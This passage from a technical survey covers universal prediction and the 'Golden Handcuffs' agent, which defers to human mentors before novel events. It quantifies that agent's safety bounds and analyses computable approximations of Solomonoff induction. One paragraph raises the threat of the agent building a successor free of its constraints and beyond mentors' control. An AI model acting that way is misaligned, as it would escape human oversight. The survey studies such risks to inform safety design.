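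1 − (L + 1) × 2/(L + 1) = −1

The same calculation works one action ahead. Suppose an action would make E happen for the first time. If K(E) is small enough compared with log₂ L, the expected value after this action is −1 or lower. But the optimiser acts only when its best action has a value above −1, and it takes the best action, so it never takes this one. With a constant C for the universal machine and the other overheads, the condition is

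L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

If L satisfies this, the optimiser never makes E happen before a mentor does.

This result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's in one respect, since it has no probability of failure and doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment. It holds even if the true environment is outside the class, although the limit on deferrals may then fail. It is consistent with the cosmic-ray argument because it describes an ideal agent whose memory never changes by accident.

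The protection weakens each time E happens. If L is about a thousand times larger than necessary, the theorem guarantees that the optimiser won't cause any of the first 37 occurrences, but it doesn't cover the 38th. So once mentors have done something often enough, the optimiser may do it too.

The agent also becomes cautious at some time steps only because their numbers have short descriptions. "Halt at step 2^30" is a short program, so a large enough L makes the optimiser defer to the mentor at that step even if nothing unusual is happening. M assigns a higher probability to a switch at such steps for the same reason.

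### The price of a large L

Suppose K(E) + C is 20 bits, γ is 0.99 and the true environment has a 100-bit description. L must then be at least 2^20, and the limit on expected safety deferrals is 1,048,576 × 100 × 69.3, or about 7 billion steps. The table shows how this limit changes with the complexity of the event:

| K(E) + C | Smallest L | Limit on expected safety deferrals | Time at one step per second |
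|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 7.1 million | 82 days |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 7.3 billion | 230 years |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 7.4 trillion | 236,000 years |

The upper limit on the number of deferrals doubles with each extra bit in the description of the event, but it takes a doubling of the environment's description length to have the same effect. A complicated disaster therefore raises the limit much more than a complicated environment does. The actual number of deferrals could be far lower, but the proof doesn't establish a smaller number that an operator could plan with.

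Real disasters may take far more than 30 bits to describe. If the shortest program that recognises one is a kilobyte long (about 8,000 bits), the limit exceeds 10^2,400 steps. Sometimes a shorter description is enough. If the disaster would begin with opening a valve that no mentor has ever opened, the agent is protected as long as L is large enough for the description "opens that valve".

### Testing the assumptions

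The safety theorem only transfers the mentors' safety to the agent. If a mentor has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the disaster at each step and takes over for 7.3 billion steps, the chance of disaster is 99.9 per cent. The exploratory stretches also keep recurring forever, so if the chance of disaster per step is fixed, however small, the disaster eventually happens. Mentors also take over from positions that the optimiser has created, as in the coin example. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this problem and say that researchers need to study how feasible safe mentors are. One advantage of their design is that a mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

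The complexity K(E) of a disaster that nobody has described is unknown, so nobody can check whether L is large enough for it. The constant C is also unknown in practice. If a designer assumes that C is 10 and it is really 60, L is too small by a factor of 2^50, and correcting L multiplies the limit on deferrals by the same factor. A designer who can write a program for the disaster has an upper limit on K(E), but could also block that disaster directly.

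The event must also be recognisable from the history and the chosen action. If the disaster becomes apparent only in the observation that follows, the theorem guarantees only that the optimiser yields to the mentor at the next step, which may be too late. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down.

No program can run the agent exactly, because the expected value that triggers a deferral is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by restricting the agent to models with limited computing time, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow and protects only against events that a program can recognise quickly.

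The agent avoids good novelty as well as bad. If an achievement has a simple description but is beyond all the mentors, the theorem implies that the optimiser won't reach it either. The optimiser can still do better than the mentors by combining familiar actions more skilfully, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does with the coin. More adventurous mentors would widen the range of permitted actions, but it is harder to be sure that they are safe.

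Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. The safety theorem rules this out only if building the successor is a simple event that no mentor has caused. Otherwise, a mentor who later takes over the original agent may have no power over the successor.

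## Computable approximations: theory and experiments

Running the Golden Handcuffs agent, or any other design based on the universal predictor M, requires approximating M, and the approximation can lose the guarantees that made M attractive. Even a predictor that is almost perfect on average can fail badly on a rare source.

### A sequence that defeats the predictor

In Putnam's diagonal argument, a program defeats a computable predictor by always outputting a symbol to which the predictor gives at most an even chance. For example, the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator first gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. If the program breaks ties by outputting 0, the first symbol is 0. The estimator then gives 1 a probability of 0.25, so the program outputs 1. This brings the forecast back to 0.5, and the next symbol is 0 again. The resulting sequence, 010101…, is easy to continue, but the estimator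 never gives the next symbol more than an even chance. Its squared error, summed over both symbols, is at least 0.5 at every step.

Context-tree weighting soon learns to predict the alternating sequence, but the same recipe produces a more complicated sequence on which it also fails. Adding a model of that sequence to the class gives a new predictor, which has its own diagonal sequence. M does better on all of these sequences, because the program for each one consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe, M's total squared error is at most about 6,900 plus a constant, while the predictor's total passes 6,900 within 14,000 symbols. The same construction fails against M only because no program can compute M's forecasts and build the sequence from them.

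A source is unlikely to produce a diagonal sequence unless someone designed the source to defeat the predictor. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* also proves that if a program can compute a sequence in a reasonable time, some simple predictor learns it. Sequences that defeat all simple predictors are therefore extremely hard to compute. But a simple predictor may be far too slow to use, and nobody knows in advance which one a given sequence requires.

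### Why the approximation has no margin of error

*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) calls a function estimable if a program can approximate it from both above and below. The program stops once its upper and lower bounds are close enough, so the user gets an answer with a margin of error. For M, a program can supply only the lower bound.

Computing an upper limit would require knowing which programs will never print the data. For example, a program might print the data seen so far, search for an odd perfect number, and print a 0 if it finds one. This program counts towards the probability of a 0 only if an odd perfect number exists, and nobody knows whether one does.

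Suppose that after a day of computing, the programs that continue the data with a 1 have a total weight of 0.03, and those that continue it with a 0 have 0.01. The normalised forecast of a 1 is 75 per cent. Overnight, a slow program with a weight of 0.05 prints the data followed by a 0, and the forecast drops to 33 per cent.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the forecasts don't even have a lower approximation. If they did, a program could search for a run of 1s after which M's forecast of another 1 exceeds one half. The search would succeed, since M learns the sequence of all 1s. The program would then add a 0 and start a new search. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give the wrong symbol a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence.

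Hutter also proves that no estimable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. The bound on total error relies on dominance, so a predictor with a known margin of error can't have that bound for every computable source.

### What remains of universality

Someone who uses M in practice has to stop the calculation and act on the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which by Putnam's argument fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule decides, a person can't carry out the method. Every usable approximation therefore lacks the one property that sets M apart, convergence on every computable source.

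He also cites a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that M is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. They answer the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by noting that predictors based on different machines eventually agree. But two computable approximations need not agree even in the limit, so the defenders can't use both answers together.

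Calling a method an approximation of M is also not very informative. Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal machine and finite limits on computation. He concludes that designers would do better to examine the assumptions built into their own methods.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend M as the optimum a learner would reach with unlimited computing power. They give the universal machine all the information the forecaster already has, and prove that another algorithm can predict better than M only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. They also cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this optimum. Their theorem explains why M is a sensible target, but Sterkenburg is right that it gives no guarantee for a method that falls short of M. Such a guarantee would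 require knowing how far the method falls short and how much the difference matters.

### How a tiny average error becomes a large one

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the shortfall by code length. A source is drawn at random according to the prior weights and generates a sequence. Their η is the average number of extra bits the approximation needs to encode that sequence, compared with the mixture. It equals the relative entropy between the mixture and the approximation, in bits, and also the amount by which a trained predictor's expected loss exceeds the minimum.

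For a source μ in the class, the approximation's total expected squared error is at most

(ln 2) × ( √log₂(1/w_μ) + √(η/w_μ) )²

which is of order ln(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ. With η = 0, it reduces to the exact mixture's bound.

Suppose η is 0.001 and the source has a weight of 2^(−20). An average excess of a thousandth of a bit over a whole sequence would be an excellent result for any training method, but η/w_μ is about 1,049, so the limit on total error rises from 13.9 to about 941. This source supplies only about one in a million of the sequences in the average, so errors that occur only on its sequences barely affect the average.

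Li and Teng show that such errors are possible. Their construction uses a source that produces one fixed sequence, and a prefix of that sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability q. After this prefix, the next N forecasts are replaced with 50–50 guesses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of excess, but only with probability q or less, so the average excess is at most qN bits. If q is 2^(−20), the allowed excess of 0.001 bits permits 1,048 replacements. If this source generates the data, the prefix is certain to occur, and each 50–50 guess adds one half to the squared error, for a total of 524.

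The table assumes η = 0.001 and a beginning whose probability has fallen to about the source's weight:

| Weight of the source | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the approximation | Useless forecasts that η allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 12 | 1 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 941 | 1,048 |
| 2^(−30) | 20.8 | 752,000 | 1.07 million |
| 2^(−40) | 27.7 | 762 million | 1.1 billion |

The run of bad forecasts can also start after any longer initial sequence, so a predictor may work perfectly for a million steps before it fails. It can then be confidently wrong, giving the correct symbol a probability of one in a million. Each such forecast adds about 20 bits of log loss instead of one, so the same total allows 52 of them. In the earlier example of a daily precaution against a disaster with a loss of a million, there can be 52 unprotected disasters in a row. The exact mixture allows at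 most one such disaster for a deterministic source with this weight.

Li and Teng prove that, for the universal mixture, errors can be of order η × 2^K(μ) for infinitely many sources μ. In their examples, each source prints a patternless string and then 0s forever. To keep η/w_μ below 1 for a source with a 100-bit description, η would have to be below about 8 × 10^(−31).

Putnam's argument also shows that no computable predictor can have a finite η relative to the universal mixture over the infinite future. If one did, its total error would be finite on every computable source, including its own diagonal sequence. But its error on that sequence is at least one half at every step. A finite η is therefore possible only up to some fixed sequence length. This limit matters little at ordinary lengths, because a diagonal sequence with a weight of 2^(−1,000) adds only about 10^(−289) bits to η over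 a trillion symbols if the forecasts stay near one half.

Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs and then checked them. The rare-prefix construction, which matters most for decisions, is short enough to verify by hand.

### Good average scores and rare failures

If the prior weights determine how often each source occurs, the approximation is almost as good as the mixture. Its total squared error, averaged over sources with these weights, exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, which is about 0.0007 in the example. The failure on the rare source adds 524 to the error on one source in about a million, which raises the average by only 0.0005.

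A test that draws its tasks from the same prior will probably miss the failure. With 10,000 tasks, the chance of including the rare source is about 1 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires about 3.1 million tasks, and each test sequence must also be long enough to reach the point where the predictor fails. A long test on common sources doesn't help, because the predictor can be perfect on all of them.

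A designer who knows which rare source matters can include more sequences from it in the training data. If one per cent of the training sequences come from that source, and the predictor reaches the same η on the new mixture, the upper bound on its total error on that source falls from 941 to about 5.8. Li and Teng use this result to support training on deliberately oversampled or synthetic data for important but rare tasks. Such training does not protect against a rare source that nobody has thought of.

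They also consider a training objective that penalises a higher power of the code length, so that rare, very bad forecasts count for more. Squaring the code length replaces the term η/w_μ with its square root, up to a constant, and adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The η in this bound measures the shortfall on the new objective, so the two bounds aren't directly comparable.

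Limited training data cause a separate problem, because a trained predictor may give zero probability to an event that never occurred in training, which makes η infinite. Li and Teng therefore use squared error instead, and prove that the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. For binary sequences of 256 symbols under a universal mixture, that probability is at most 2^(−256), so the proof guarantees little with fewer than about 10^154 training sequences, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

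### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate M. In principle, one can draw sequences from M by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording what it prints. But there are infinitely many programs, some never stop, and outputs can be endless, so the researchers limited program length, computing steps and output length. As these limits grow, the distribution of the outputs approaches M.

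The network learns to predict each symbol of an output from the symbols before it. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the network approaches the normalised version of M if it can represent the right forecasts and learns to make them in training. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

They sampled programs from a different distribution because most random programs do nothing interesting, and this produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting mixture is still universal because it equals M on another universal machine. The change can still matter for an imperfect network. By Li and Teng's bound, if program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, switching the test from one machine to the other can multiply the effect of η by as much as 4^c, about a million for c = 10.

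Nobody can compute M's forecasts to check the networks against them, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on short-memory sources, for which context-tree weighting gives the best possible forecasts. They drew random trees up to 24 levels deep and tested networks of three sizes on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols each, with three training runs per network. Larger networks did better for every architecture. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, matched the best possible average score. The LSTMs also worked on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in the main test.

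In the tests with universal machines, large Transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks, which Grau-Moya and colleagues take as a sign that the networks had picked up reusable patterns. These experiments showed that ordinary networks can learn to forecast like a Bayesian mixture. But the scores are averages over the kind of sequences used in training, where Li and Teng's theory predicts success. A source with a weight of 2^(−20) would have had a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing among 6,000 sequences, and the main test could not have detected any failure after symbol 256.

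Li and Teng describe a 2026 follow-up in which Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues treat this kind of training as a form of compression. The follow-up lists the effects of limited networks and imperfect training as an open problem, which Li and Teng's bounds begin to address.

### Agents that plan by sampling

An approximation of AIXI needs a planner as well as a predictor. AIXI considers every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. With four actions, eight possible percepts and a horizon of ten steps, it must evaluate 32^10, or about 10^15, sequences, in addition to computing the mixture.

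In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented the first version of AIXI that a computer could run. It replaces the universal mixture with an extended form of context-tree weighting, and the full search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. They report encouraging results on a range of problems with chance events and hidden information. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the predictor to use logical statements about the history, which lets designers add background knowledge.

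These agents show that the theory can guide the design of working programs. The theory's guarantees for all computable environments don't apply to them, because context-tree weighting covers a much smaller class of environments.

Sampling also introduces error, even if the forecast is exactly right. Suppose an action has a two-in-a-million chance of a disaster with a loss of a million, so its expected loss is 2. A planner that samples 10,000 futures for this action will draw no disaster about 98 per cent of the time. It will then estimate the loss as zero, which omits the event that should determine the choice. A planner designed to look for disasters could correct this, but only for the disasters its designer specified.

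### Prediction within a time limit

A computable predictor can be universal for a smaller class of predictors. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) considers the primitive recursive predictors, which are roughly the programs in which every loop has a limit set before it starts. These predictors can reread the whole history and use ever more memory, so they can predict sequences that a predictor with fixed memory cannot. One example is the sequence that lists all binary words in order, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on.

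In the limit, the combined predictor does as well as the best member of the class. By Putnam's argument, it can't belong to the class, so it must be slower than any primitive recursive program. For practical use, the forecaster needs a much tighter bound on computing time.

The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. Unlike K, it is computable, because a computer can run every candidate program for that many steps. But there are about 10^30 candidates of 100 bits, so this search is usually infeasible. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* surveys a way to avoid it. If an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity, then efficient prediction is possible for sequences from efficiently computable sources.

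Standard conjectures in cryptography imply that no such algorithm exists for the general case. Suppose a 1,000-bit program stretches a secret 256-bit key into a very long stream of symbols. The most-probable-symbol predictor based on M makes at most about 1,256 errors, plus a constant. If the generator is secure, no efficient predictor does noticeably better than random guessing, which makes about 500,000 errors in the first million symbols. The stream can be generated without knowing which efficient predictor is in use, unlike a diagonal sequence, which is designed to defeat a specific one.

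*Learning with Simulators* (2026) helps to show which part of approximating M is hard. A computer can easily sample from a time-bounded version of M by running random programs for a limited time. Sampling continuations of a particular history is much harder. If the history has a probability of 2^(−100), a computer that tries random programs needs about 10^30 attempts to find one that reproduces it. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that efficient prediction is possible for all time-bounded sources if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) don't exist. Their proof uses an efficient sampler of continuations, which can't exist under the usual cryptographic assumptions.

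Another approach is to replace K with a measure of complexity that is easier to work with. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) develops polynomial-time predictors for highly repetitive sequences, with provable limits on their mistakes. One of its measures is the size of the smallest finite machine that computes the symbol at time t from the digits of t. Two states are enough for the sequence whose symbol at time t is 1 when the binary form of t contains an odd number of 1s. Another natural measure is the length of the shortest list of instructions that builds the sequence by joining earlier pieces. For instance, twenty instructions that each double the string produce more than a million symbols from a single one.

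*Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) reports that for some such measures, if a sequence's complexity grows only like a power of the logarithm of its length, the number of mistakes does too. If that power is two, the predictor makes on the order of 400 mistakes in the first million symbols and 900 in the first billion, ignoring constants. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the sequence. There is no useful bound of this kind for the output of a secure generator, even though its program is short, because an efficient predictor that made so few mistakes would break the generator.
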